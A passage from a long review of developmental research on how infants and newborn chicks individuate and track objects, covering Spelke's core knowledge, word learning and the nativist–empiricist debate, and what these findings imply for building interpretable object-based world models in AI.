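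Even twelve-month-olds do not use every difference they can see when working out how many objects there are. In later experiments by Xu and her colleagues, reviewed by Baillargeon and colleagues, they failed to infer two objects when both were balls, although one was large, red and glittery and the other was a small patterned football. In a 2011 study, twelve-month-olds succeeded with a crocodile and a bed but failed with a crocodile and a giraffe. The categories infants first use to tell how many objects there are may therefore be broader than the ones adults name.

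### Why younger infants pass easier tests

Other experiments suggest that much younger infants can use features to individuate objects. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, distinguish event mapping from event monitoring. Mapping requires the infant to compare a new scene with a memory of an old one, as in Xu and Carey's task, where the infant watches toys come and go and then sees the stage without the screen. Monitoring only requires the infant to notice whether the successive parts of one event fit together.

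In Wilcox and Baillargeon's monitoring task, a box went behind a screen and a ball came out the other side. Some infants saw a screen wide enough to hide both objects at once, and others saw one that was too narrow. With the narrow screen, the event looks impossible only to someone who thinks the box and the ball are two objects. Infants aged seven and a half months, and even those aged four and a half months, looked longer when the screen was narrow. The companion paper, *Object Individuation in Infancy* (1998), therefore proposes a different reading of Xu and Carey's results, in which ten-month-olds can use features but find the mapping difficult.

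To explain the difficulty, Baillargeon and colleagues later proposed that an infant who watches a physical event builds a two-layer description of it. The structural layer records where the objects are and what broad categories they fall into, such as whether they can move by themselves and whether they are open or closed. The variable layer records details such as size and shape, but only those the infant has learned are useful for that type of event. For objects that pass behind others, infants start using shape at about four and a half months, pattern at about seven and a half and colour at about eleven and a half.

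When the duck and the ball come out one at a time, their positions don't show whether there are one or two objects. Both are closed things that move, so the structural layer of a ten-month-old's description contains one object. The variable layer contains two shapes and two sizes, which implies two objects. Once the experimenter removes the screen, the infant has to start a new description and transfer the objects to it. Baillargeon and colleagues propose that this transfer fails when the two layers imply different numbers of objects, leaving the infant with no expectation at all. By 12 months, the structural layer also includes categories such as "ball" and "duck", so both layers imply two objects. Two different balls share a category, so the layers again imply different numbers, which would explain why twelve-month-olds fail with two balls.

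This explains a good deal, including why infants who fail seem indifferent rather than convinced that there is one toy. But the transfer rule is an assumption added to fit the individuation results. Baillargeon and colleagues also use infants' successes to work out which broad categories the structural layer contains, such as humanlike and other objects, so those successes provide little independent support. Lin and colleagues (2024) still treat the question as open enough to compare three accounts. Xu and Carey's account is based on kinds, the mapping account is the second, and a newer one attributes the failure to a conflict between a system that tracks objects and one that reasons about physical events.

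If either of the last two accounts is right, the number of objects can be present in one part of an infant's mind but unavailable to another. Something similar could happen in an AI world model, so a researcher who found two ball-shaped patterns in one layer of a network could not conclude that the network treats them as two balls when it makes forecasts.

### What a name adds

Infants begin to understand their first nouns at about the age when they start to pass Xu and Carey's test. Xu and Carey asked parents which of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" their babies understood, and compared the answers with looking times for 23 ten-month-olds. The 13 who knew at most one word looked at two toys for 10.1 seconds and at one toy for 6.3. The ten who knew two or three words looked for 6.0 seconds at each, much like infants who pass the test. The groups were small, the parents were guessing,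 and the experiments were not designed to test for a link between words and looking times. However, a 2006 study cited by Baillargeon and colleagues found the same link in infants of 10 and 11 months.

A correlation of this kind might arise because infants learn kinds from words, or because they learn words once they have the kinds. To test whether words help, Xu (2002), in *The role of language in acquiring object kind concepts in infancy*, showed nine-month-olds two toys that came out alternately while an experimenter named them. The infants responded to the final display as if they expected two objects when each toy had its own name, but not when both toys had the same name. Two different tones, two other sounds or two different emotional expressions did not help, so the effect is hard to explain by infants paying more attention to a contrast.

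A 2005 experiment by Xu, Cote and Baker shows that infants can use names to judge how many objects a box holds without seeing inside it. An experimenter looked into a box whose contents were hidden from twelve-month-olds and said either one unfamiliar name twice or two different names. After finding one object inside, the infants searched longer for another if they had heard two names. Names also affect what infants expect about properties they cannot see. In *Do Early Nouns Refer to Kinds or Distinct Shapes?*, ten-month-olds expected objects with different names to make different sounds and objects with the same name to make the same sound, whatever the objects looked like.

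Xu suggests that a word works as an "essence placeholder", leading the infant to assume that there is a kind here whose nature can be filled in later. Spelke gives a different explanation, which Dillon summarises in *Divisive language*. One of the infant's systems registers a single moving body, another registers two distinct forms, and the first normally takes precedence. A noun combines the two, so that the infant represents a cup as both a moving body and a thing with a certain form. Baillargeon and colleagues doubt that infants need words to use categories for counting. Much younger infants already sort things into categories, and experimenters can get them to use these categories by showing them what the objects do, without naming them. Mendes, Rakoczy and Call found in 2008 that great apes can also use features to work out how many objects there are. Names seem to be only one effective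 way to make an infant use a category for counting.

### Objects, or patterns of features?

Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel (2020), in *Coming from a world without objects*, give words a much larger role. They argue that infants may not individuate objects at all in their first year. On their view, infants notice features such as colours, shapes and textures, learn which patterns of features tend to follow which, and look longer when a pattern breaks. They call such a creature a feature placer, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson. When a ball goes behind a screen, a feature placer registers one familiar pattern following another, without representing a lasting object.

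Their first argument, taken from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, is that expectations do not reveal an ontology, because two creatures can expect exactly the same events while dividing the world up differently. They support this with neural networks, such as one from 2016 that predicted the next frames of a video without explicitly representing objects, and a robot from 2004 whose camera movements on one of Baillargeon's tasks resembled infants' looking.

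The second argument is that individuation, which lets a creature treat something as the same individual again, requires at least an implicit grasp of identity. Hildebrandt and colleagues think this grasp requires a system of places independent of how things look. They suggest that children build one by learning demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that" or "here" and "there". When a child calls something "this", someone across the room has to call it "that". The choice of word depends on where the speaker is, not on the thing's features, so a child who masters the switch has to think of a single thing that both words pick out.

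Hildebrandt and colleagues also reinterpret a 2008 experiment in which nine-month-olds saw an adult either reach for an object or point to it while talking to them. The object was then briefly hidden, and when it reappeared, either its location or its appearance had changed. Infants who had seen the adult reach looked longer when the location had changed, while those who had seen the adult point looked longer when the appearance had changed. The original researchers thought that infants expect pointing adults to teach them about kinds of things. Hildebrandt and colleagues reply that an infant who could not represent individual objects would also treat the information as general.

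A related paper, *Why Not Just Features?* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020), draws a stronger conclusion from the duck and the ball. It argues that objects have spatiotemporal criteria of identity, so infants who used such criteria would not keep failing to expect two objects. This step is weak because the positions and movements in that event are compatible with one object or with two, and only the features show that there are two. An infant who relied on spatiotemporal criteria alone should be undecided, which is how ten-month-olds behave.

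Xu and Carey also found positive evidence for spatiotemporal tracking. They repeated the experiment on 24 ten-month-olds, using two narrow screens and identical toys. When nothing crossed the gap between the screens, infants looked longer at one toy than at two (9.3 seconds against 7.5). When a toy did cross the gap, they looked longer at two. Only the path differed between the two cases. Hildebrandt and colleagues can answer that a toy crossing the gap is itself a pattern of features in the visual field, and that infants have seen many such patterns. But a feature placer then has to learn a separate regularity for each type of event, while an infant who tracks paths needs only one rule.

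Meltzoff and Moore (2009) develop this alternative in *Numerical identity and the development of object permanence*. They propose that infants first treat a stationary object as the same one if it is in the same place, and a moving object as the same one if it is on the same trajectory. Young infants give these criteria priority over appearance, so they accept an object that looks different when it comes out from behind a screen, as long as it appears where its path leads. Infants then learn which features stay the same by watching objects they have already singled out. An infant who identified objects only by their features would have no obvious way to learn that a hand changes shape and a cup does not, because that requires knowing that it was the same hand before and after.

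Meltzoff and Moore credit infants with less than Spelke does. In their account, a young infant can reidentify an object without supposing that it existed anywhere while out of sight, much as a viewer can recognise a figure that leaves a television picture and comes back. Their ten hypotheses are also a theory of development. The evidence that infants at first make no use of features does not fit well with the result for the box and ball behind the narrow screen.

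The philosopher Stephen Butterfill answers the challenge in his lecture notes *Ramiro's Challenges*. He argues that no experiment could logically rule out an explanation by features, because any difference in the number of objects comes with some difference in features. Researchers can only test specific theories against each other, and Spelke's experiments ruled out the rivals of their day. Butterfill also points to signature limits, the characteristic errors that identify a system. Infants go wrong where adult object tracking does, for example when a cracker breaks in two, which is a reason to think that they use the same tracking system. He also denies that infants need a concept of identity, because a system can follow Spelke's principles in sorting surfaces into lasting objects without having any concepts.

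Hildebrandt and colleagues propose two tests that would be more informative. In the first, a child would have to find a toy with a special history, such as the one that fell off the table, in a row of identical toys. In the second, a child would have to put a treasured toy away with identical toys, and could choose a container with a partition to keep it separate. A child who cares which toy is which should choose the partition.

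On present evidence, spatiotemporal tracking explains the infant results more simply. But Hirsch's point is still a serious one for AI, because we can't assume that AI systems share our evolutionary history. Researchers would have to look inside a network to find out whether it represents objects.

### Quine's rabbit and a prior for whole objects

The second premise of the argument about AI is that the object principles help people share concepts and learn one another's words. To do that, the principles would have to solve the problem in Quine's "gavagai" example, in which a linguist tries to work out what a speaker means by "gavagai". Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to an undetached part of a rabbit and to a stage in its life, so the linguist cannot tell from pointing which of these the word means. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the linguist already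 knows which of the speaker's words means "same".

Probability theory shows why more examples cannot settle the matter. Let *R* be the hypothesis that the word means "rabbit", *U* the hypothesis that it means "undetached rabbit part", and *d* everything the learner has seen and heard. By Bayes' rule,

P(*R* | *d*) / P(*U* | *d*) = [P(*d* | *R*) / P(*d* | *U*)] × [P(*R*) / P(*U*)]

Since every scene fits both hypotheses equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. A child who starts out thinking "rabbit" is a hundred times more likely will still think so after seeing any number of rabbits. Communication depends on the speaker having started with similar odds.

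The object principles would supply such a prior. An attached ear moves with the rest of the rabbit, so by cohesion it is not a separate object. By continuity, the rabbit that runs behind a bush is the same one that comes out, so a momentary stage of the rabbit is also a poor candidate for the word's meaning. A learner who assumes that new words name whole objects can therefore discard both of Quine's alternatives before hearing any words. But this learner still does not know whether the word means "rabbit", "animal", "pet" or the name of this particular rabbit, because all four apply to the same Spelke object.

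Quine also suggested that children do not have the idea of a countable individual until they learn the grammar for it, such as plurals and "another". Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, cites the infant experiments as evidence against this. Babies who expect two objects behind two screens already represent at least one sortal, "physical object", well before they know any grammar.

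Wentworth and Lorell's argument from the speed of word learning supports the same conclusion. In their model, a mind first sorts what it observes into clusters and only then attaches words to them. The argument shows that these units must exist before a child learns the particular word, but not that they exist before all language, since a two-year-old who learns a word in one go has already heard many others. It also does not show that the units are Spelke objects or that they are innate. Only experiments on what children take new words to mean can connect the speed of learning with objects in particular.

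### Names for things and names for stuff

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) showed two-year-olds something unfamiliar and gave it a made-up name. In some trials it was a solid object, and in others a non-solid substance, such as a cream or gel, arranged in a shape. The children then saw two more displays. One had the original shape in a new material, and the other had the original material in new shapes and a different number of pieces. The children had to say which display the name also applied to.

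When the children had heard the name used for a solid object, they chose the display with the same shape and number. When they had heard it used for a substance, they chose the same substance and ignored how many pieces it was in. *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, Soja's doctoral thesis, reports the same pattern across three experiments, with size as well as shape and number.

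English grammar marks this distinction, as in "a cup" and "some sand". The children's choices did not depend on how much of this grammar they knew, or on whether the experimenter's phrasing suggested an object or a substance. This is contrary to Quine's suggestion, which implies that children should draw the distinction only once they have mastered the grammar. The pattern was specific to naming, since children chose differently when the experimenters asked them to match the displays without giving a name. Two-year-olds therefore seem to expect a word for a solid thing to apply to whole objects of that sort, and a word for a substance to apply to any amount of it.

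Imai and Gentner (1997) repeated the study with speakers of English and of Japanese, aged from two years to adulthood. Japanese grammar does not divide nouns for inanimate things into countable and uncountable ones, so Japanese children cannot learn to distinguish objects from substances that way. They used complex objects such as a wooden whisk, substances such as sand in the shape of an S, and simple objects such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax. Two-year-olds in both groups treated complex objects and substances differently, which supports Soja and colleagues. But with simple objects, American children tended to extend the name to things of the same shape, while Japanese children were more willing to extend it to things of the same material.

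A lump of wax meets Spelke's definition of an object as well as a whisk does, and infants would presumably track it in the same way. The meaning of the word for it depends partly on the language the child is learning. People who share the object principles may therefore agree about which thing is in front of them and still understand the word for it differently.

### Learning words without built-in objects

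If a learner could learn names for things without starting from object principles, those principles would matter less for sharing words than the second premise suggests. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a neural network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered about one per cent of the child's waking life over that time and contained some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances, mostly by the parents.

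One part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the image and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. Nobody specified in advance that scenes contain objects, that objects hold together or that words tend to name them. In the test, the network had to choose which of four images matched a word. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time over 22 words, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With pictures of isolated objects that looked quite different from anything in the recordings, it scored 34.7 per cent over 64 words.

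To check whether the result depended on this particular child, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of video from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings could learn to match words with their referents, though what they learned varied from child to child. Ke and colleagues (2025) examined the original network and found individual units in its visual part that respond to kinds of object it had never learned a word for. This fits the idea that the units come first and the words attach later, but here the units came from training.

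These networks show that a learner can connect many common nouns with the right sort of picture without built-in object principles. Matching nouns to pictures is only one of the four tasks at the start of this section. A network can choose the picture with a ball in it without identifying where the ball ends, whether there are two balls or whether it is the same ball as in the previous frame. It could succeed by recognising the surroundings in which people talk about balls, much as the image classifier mentioned earlier recognised wolves by the snow. Vong and colleagues found that for some words the network responded mainly to the part of the image that contained the named thing, which suggests that it was not relying on the background alone. But nobody has shown that it would extend a new name to whole objects after one example, as Soja's two-year-olds did.

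The second premise therefore holds better for picking out objects than for classifying them. Infants pick out bounded, moving things months before they understand nouns, and two-year-olds learning languages as different as English and Japanese take a new word for a complex object to mean the whole thing. Someone who asked an AI system with the same prior about "that thing on the pedestal" could reasonably expect it to pick out the same thing, but not necessarily to mean the same by "diamond". Infants start to distinguish kinds of objects later, names help them do so, and the language a child hears affects what those names cover, at least for simple objects. A system would therefore have to learn kinds from people even if it began with all of Spelke's principles.

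## Innate or learned: the nativist and empiricist accounts, and what each implies for AI

Nativism is the view that infants' object knowledge is largely unlearned. Empiricism is the view that infants largely learn it, perhaps in their first weeks, through general mechanisms they also use to learn about other things. The dispute bears on the third premise of the argument, that an AI's world model can have the same units as an infant's. If infants learn those units, an AI with the right experience might learn them too, but if evolution supplied them, engineers may have to build them into an AI.

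### Three things that could be innate

Everyone in this debate thinks that infants start with something. Even the classical empiricists assumed innate senses and an innate ability to learn by association, as Spelke points out in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024). The two sides disagree about what else infants start with.

The strongest claim is that infants have innate content, such as an expectation that an object still exists when it goes out of sight. A weaker claim is that they have an innate architecture and innate learning rules. For example, a brain that readily links events close together in time might quickly learn that objects persist, but it would not start out with that knowledge. Infants could also have attentional biases that direct them to the right things to learn from. In a commentary on the précis, the neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara notes that newly hatched chicks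 turn towards face-like patterns and anything that moves like an animal. A polecat's face attracts them as much as a hen's, so they do not seem to know what a hen looks like, but the bias normally leads them to their mother.

| What is innate | Example from animals | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An expectation that a hidden object still exists | A rule or variable for hidden objects that designers write into the model |
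| Architecture and learning rules | A tendency to link events close together in time | The layout of the network and the objective it trains on |
| Biases of attention | A chick's preference for face-like patterns | The choice of training data |

It can be hard to tell whether an animal has an innate representation or an innate mechanism for learning one. Indigo buntings, a species of migratory songbird, learn to navigate by watching the night sky. Susan Carey thinks they use an innate mechanism for learning this one thing to acquire a new representation. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) objects that the birds may have a representation of the north star from the start and only learn facts about it.

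In her response to commentaries on the précis, Spelke calls a cognitive system innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it applies to, and learned if the infant's encounters with those things shaped it. Suppose a brain trained itself before birth on its own spontaneous activity and so came to expect lasting objects. Its object system would be innate under this definition, because the brain had not yet encountered any objects. An engineer would call that process training, so a system can be both innate and trained. A nativist could therefore be right about infants even if no gene specifies anything about objects.

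### The nativist case

Spelke's 2022 book *What Babies Know* argues that people have at least six innate systems of core knowledge: for objects, places, number, the forms of things, agents and social beings. These systems lie between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but they represent properties we can't see directly, such as the solidity of an object we haven't touched.

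Part of the evidence is how early the abilities appear. In 2006, Valenza and colleagues found that newborn humans perceive a partly hidden rod as connected when it moves in rapid jumps. Earlier tests, which used a gliding rod, had not found this ability in newborns, though four-month-olds have it. A 1995 study had found it in newly hatched chicks, so the earlier results could have suggested that humans learn what chicks are born with. Vallortigara's explanation is that humans are born with the mechanism too, but newborns perceive smooth motion too poorly for the usual test to reveal it.

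An ability can also appear late without being learned. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues raised cats in the dark and then put them on a "visual cliff", a glass platform with the floor just below the glass on one side and far below it on the other. At first the cats walked onto both sides. Within days, as their vision matured, they began to avoid the deep side, even though all their experience of the glass suggested that it was safe.

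Spelke also points to how abstract the early knowledge is. Ten-month-olds expect objects to be solid and to move continuously, yet they fail Xu and Carey's test with the duck and the ball. If children built up their knowledge from familiar things, we might expect them to learn about ducks and balls first and about objects in general later.

The third kind of evidence is that the same abilities and limits appear in adults and in other species. In 1988 Spelke thought that infants represent objects by explicit reasoning, which she now calls a mistake. Research by Brian Scholl and others persuaded her that adults still use the infant system without noticing, and that it has limits of attention and memory that do not affect their conscious reasoning about objects. Spelke also argues that a system shared by distantly related species probably arose in a common ancestor. It then had to be useful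 to descendants in very different habitats, so it is more likely to concern something general, such as plants, than something specific, such as coconuts.

Spelke favours a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that this system works like the physics engine in a video game. A physics engine stores the size, rough shape, mass, position and motion of each object, and uses approximately Newtonian rules to compute where everything will be a moment later. This would be a world model whose latent variables are the properties of objects, which is what the argument about AI requires. None of this explains how a brain comes to have such a system. Spelke guesses that activity before birth might simulate solid bodies moving about, much as the retinas of fetal mice, before their eyes open, produce patterns of activity like those that moving forward will later cause.

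### The empiricist and constructivist case

The best-known argument for innate knowledge is the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made about grammar. Sloutsky (2010), in *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development*, sets it out as follows: correct generalisation requires many constraints, the environment provides few, and so the rest must come from somewhere else. Sloutsky accepts that the conclusion follows but asks how anyone knows that the environment provides so little. The doubt seems especially reasonable for objects, because an infant sees things pass behind other things all day, and almost every example obeys the principles.

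Jean Piaget rejected both extremes. On his constructivist view, children build their knowledge by interacting with their surroundings, which is why he took a baby's failure to search for a hidden toy so seriously. Later constructivists such as Meltzoff and Moore, whose rules for reidentifying objects appear in the previous section, hold that infants start with more than Piaget assumed.

The psychologist Scott Johnson argues that infants learn after birth to perceive partly hidden objects as whole. As Sloutsky summarises the account, the ability to detect edges may develop in the womb, but infants at first perceive a partly hidden object as whole only when several cues support it, such as a small gap, aligned edges and common motion. With experience they need these cues less. The perceptual account by Bremner, Slater and Johnson also favours learning. The newborns who perceived the jumping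 rod as connected are evidence against any account in which this ability appears only after months of practice. But they succeeded only under special conditions, which is roughly what we would expect of beginners if Johnson is right.

Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, ask whether a general-purpose learner could get the object principles from very little data. They took a method that researchers had already used to model how people learn concepts and language, and applied it to short videos. A neural network first compresses each frame into a grid of codes. For each code, the model makes a map of the cells where it occurs. It then searches for programs that predict how each map will change from frame to frame, and judges a program *H* against the data *D* by Bayes' rule:

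P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*H*) × P(*D* | *H*)

The first term on the right favours simple programs, and the second favours programs that predict the frames well.

Fränken and colleagues tested the model on eight tiny worlds of ten images each. In one, a block passed behind a larger one and came out the other side. The model found a program that moves the block sideways by a fixed amount, which gives it a position even in the frames where it is out of sight. The model therefore in effect represented a hidden object. It had more trouble when the block never came out. Three other worlds contained a small block and a large one. The model represented them as one object if they moved together and as two if only one of them moved, as infants do. It usually needed to try about a thousand programs.

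The model has no innate content about objects, but its architecture provides a good deal. Its basic operations include shifting a whole map sideways or up and down, and anything moved this way keeps its shape, so much of cohesion and rigidity is built in before the model processes any frames. Fränken and colleagues also trained the compression network separately beforehand, which they name as a limitation. Continuity is less built in. The model can do arithmetic on the frame number, so it could presumably express a rule by which a block jumps back and forth between two places, and would learn that rule in a world that worked that way.

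Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) argue in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution, and so leaves out the developmental mechanisms that produce it in each infant. Spelke replies that they set an impossible standard, because they want researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. No experiment can rule out every kind, since even an animal raised in the dark is stimulated by its own heartbeat. This is a fair answer to their demand, but it does not supply the missing mechanism, and the précis contains only the guess about prenatal activity. When another critic, Reid, suggested that fetuses learn from light that reaches the womb, Spelke answered that animals kept in darkness see at least as well at birth as newborn humans do. Her hunch was that experience does shape the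 fetal brain, but that the brain generates the most important experiences itself.

### Raising chicks in controlled worlds

Experiments on infants a few months old cannot settle the matter because, as *Origins of Knowledge* points out, their results are compatible with both very fast learning and abilities that infants never had to learn. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to control everything an infant sees from birth. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that nobody does this with humans because it would be unethical and because a newborn will usually complete only a few test trials. Chicks, however, can walk on their first day and do not need a parent. They also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and trying to stay near it, so an experimenter can tell where a chick thinks the thing is by watching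 where the chick goes.

Chicks can learn a lot about objects from very little visual experience. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes a study in which each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees. The chicks could later recognise the object from unfamiliar angles, even though a new angle can change the image more than a different object would. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities found in chicks raised with one object, including separating objects from their backgrounds and finding hidden objects.

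Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke (2024), tested whether experience could teach chicks that hidden objects do not stay where they are, in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They incubated the eggs in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move the chicks into white chambers with a screen at each end. They fed the chicks grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain does not hold its shape as an object does.

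In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed virtual object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of it. During the tests that followed, two virtual screens rose from the floor when a chick approached the object. In some trials, the object moved behind one of them. In others, a screen slid in front of the object and then back to its place, with the object still behind it, so the chick never saw the object move to its final position and had to infer its location from the screen's movement. The computer then recorded for two minutes which screen the chick stayed near.

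In the second experiment, eight more chicks saw an object disappear behind a screen thousands of times in their first four days. For four of them, the object always reappeared from behind the same screen, while for the other four it always reappeared from behind a different one, which no continuous path would allow. The object's reappearance was equally predictable for both groups. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks got no further evidence either way.

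| What the chicks had seen | Test | Chicks that stayed mainly by the screen the object should be behind, in the first minute |
|---|---|---|
| The object, never out of sight | Object moves behind a screen | 8 of 8 |
| The object, never out of sight | Screen covers the object and carries it off | 7 of 8 |
| Object reappears where it went | Object moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 |
| Object reappears behind the other screen | Object moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 |

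The last row is surprising because chicks that had only ever seen the object teleport still waited where it had disappeared, and behaved almost exactly like the chicks from the natural world. The birds averaged well over a thousand trials each, so the results for individual birds are reliable. But with only four birds in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the unnatural world.

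Experience does matter in other ways. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place do worse on object permanence. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. A chick therefore seems to need some experience of smoothly moving, solid-looking things, but hidden teleportation does not change its behaviour.

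### What the chicks may have had from the start

Wood and colleagues describe object permanence as an inductive bias, a limit on what the chick's brain can learn from its data. They suggest the bias could come from training before hatching. Spontaneous waves of activity cross the developing retina, and each wave is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a connected path, much like a Spelke object. Brains also strengthen the connection between two neurons depending on when they fire, which favours whatever persists. A brain that learned from these waves, and then became less open to change, might keep expecting lasting objects whatever it saw later.

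Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested part of this idea on transformers, a general type of neural network that starts without built-in knowledge of vision. They generated up to 160,000 images of simulated chick retinal waves and trained the networks to represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later ones to shapes, as in newborn animals. Neither sensitivity developed when the researchers scrambled the order of the images. They conclude that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system. This seems too strong, because the training rule already favours things that change slowly, and an animal still has to inherit both its learning rule and the machinery that makes the waves. They also did not test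 whether the networks still represent an object once it is hidden.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests another explanation in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* (2024). Byrnes takes the results at face value and accepts that a bias in learning or training on retinal waves could explain them, but favours a mechanism that does not learn. The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, contains a map of the visual field and turns an animal's eyes and head towards anything worth looking at. Byrnes proposes that it continually estimates, for each point on the map, how likely it is that something worth approaching is there. When the image at that point moves, the estimate moves with it. Such a system works only in a world where interesting things do not teleport, but it would have evolved for that world, and four days of contrary evidence would not change it.

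Byrnes calls this a hunch, but it fits the data better than one might expect. It explains why chicks wait where the object disappeared. It also seems to explain the harder trials, since the estimate could move with the screen that slid in front of the object. Spelke's own evidence gives some support for locating the process in the superior colliculus, because newborns need jumping motion to perceive a connected rod, and reliance on such motion is typical of processing there.

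If Byrnes is right, the experiment shows less about objects than its title suggests. A map that marks "something good is over there" would produce the right behaviour without representing the object itself, its boundaries or its identity, so it could not be used to answer a question such as "Is that the same diamond?"

### From chicks to infants

Applying these results to humans assumes that bird and mammal brains do similar things. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* argues that the two share circuits for processing sensory input, with similar cells and connections, although mammals arrange these circuits in layers and birds in clusters. Byrnes notes that the last common ancestor of chickens and rodents lived about 300 million years ago, and admits not having checked in detail how similar the relevant parts of their brains are.

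The two species also have different needs. A chick has to follow its mother on its first day, so natural selection would strongly favor ready-made expectations. A human infant is carried about for months and has time to learn. Wood and colleagues accept that their result may not extend to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly. Vallortigara argues the opposite, that learning is slow and risky, so there would be little evolutionary advantage in replacing a mechanism that already worked. Even chicks have gaps in their knowledge. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, they have trouble predicting where a ball will come to rest from the direction it was moving when it disappeared.

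The chick studies are good evidence that an animal can act as if hidden objects persist before it has seen any object hidden. They make the nativist account of human infants more plausible but do not establish it. They also leave open whether the chick starts with innate content about objects, a learning rule that has already run on retinal waves, or a reflex.

### Three inferences from animals to AI

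The developmental evidence bears on AI only through further inferences, and none of the experiments on infants or chicks tests them.

**If a general learner gets these units from ordinary experience, an AI may get them too.** Fränken and colleagues' model is a very small-scale example. Pandey and colleagues report that transformers can also learn to recognise an object from the same limited experience that chicks get. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) make a similar case on a larger scale, and the next section discusses them.

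The inference depends heavily on the experience being ordinary. An infant sees one unbroken stream, but many videos contain cuts, where objects vanish or change place. Spelke notes that infants sometimes fail to show an expectation of continuous motion when experimenters use videotaped events instead of real objects, and suspects that editing is the cause. Visible jumps impaired object permanence in chicks, and scrambled images prevented the transformers from developing any of the expected structure. An AI trained on heavily edited video may therefore learn a weaker version of continuity, or separate rules for what happens within a shot and between shots.

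A system can also expect the right events without representing objects as units, as the discussion of feature placers showed. Evidence that infants learn to expect the right events would make it likely that an AI can learn this too, but it would not show that the AI stores what it learns as objects.

**If the units come from evolved wiring, an AI may lack them unless its designers build them in.** This is the weakest of the three inferences. Evolution gives animals knowledge that they need before they could learn it, such as how to find their mother on the first day. An AI has no such deadline, and developers can train it on far more video than an infant could watch. Even if an infant's first few weeks provide too little information to learn the units, decades of recordings may provide enough for an AI. Innateness in animals is therefore evidence that something is hard to learn quickly, and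 only indirect evidence that it is hard to learn at all.

The nativist account supports building objects into an AI more strongly for legibility than for prediction. If infants divide the world into objects only because evolution happened to wire them that way, an AI that learned everything from data might predict just as well with different units. Designers who wanted it to use objects, so that people could understand it, would then have to build them in.

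Designers who build priors into an AI would also have to keep later training from erasing them. The chicks' expectation survived thousands of counterexamples, whereas further training can change any part of an ordinary network if the change improves its fit to the data. Wood and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a "prenatal" phase of training followed by a critical period, after which some of what they have learned becomes hard to change. Vallortigara also thinks priors may need such periods to work well. The drawback is that a wrong prior would be as hard to correct in the system as it was in the chicks. For example, an AI that watched computer screens, where windows vanish and reappear elsewhere, would need to suspend its expectation of continuity.

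If unrelated lineages separately evolved to represent the world as bounded, lasting objects, the most likely reason would be that the world is easy to predict in those terms. This would be the most encouraging result for the argument about AI, because an AI might come to represent objects for the same reason.

But chicks and humans may not be independent cases. Spelke explains their resemblance by proposing that both inherited the system from a common ancestor, in which case it evolved only once. Its survival still suggests that it is useful, because a system that had become useless would probably have decayed over 300 million years. However, this shows only that representing objects helps animals that eat, flee and follow their parents, not that any good predictor will represent them. Better evidence for the broader claim would come from animals such as octopuses, whose eyes and large brains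 evolved separately from those of vertebrates.

Artificial networks provide more independent cases, since they share no ancestor with either species. The transformers that became sensitive to edges and shapes from retinal waves are a modest example of convergence. They were not wholly independent, because their learning rule favours slow change, as brains seem to. Sensitivity to edges and shapes also falls well short of representing objects that persist behind a screen.

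## Object principles in AI models: built in, trained in or learned unaided

The third premise is that an AI's world model can have the same units as an infant's. Engineers can design a network around objects, train it on examples chosen to teach how objects behave, or do neither and see whether it learns to represent objects from ordinary video.

A video model that always shows a ball coming out again after it rolls behind a sofa behaves as if the ball persists, but a person would have something to read inside the model only if it keeps a variable for the ball's position. Most tests of AI models measure behaviour, as looking-time experiments do with infants. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) notes that the standard benchmarks do not by themselves explain how a model organises physical information internally.

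### Slots that compete for an image

The usual way to build objects into a network is to give it slots, fixed compartments that each hold the description of one object. The best-known method for filling them is Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. The network first turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. Each slot starts out as a partly random vector, and the network computes a score *s*<sub>ik</sub> for how well location *i* matches slot *k*. It then converts the scores into weights:

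*w*<sub>ik</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>ik</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>)

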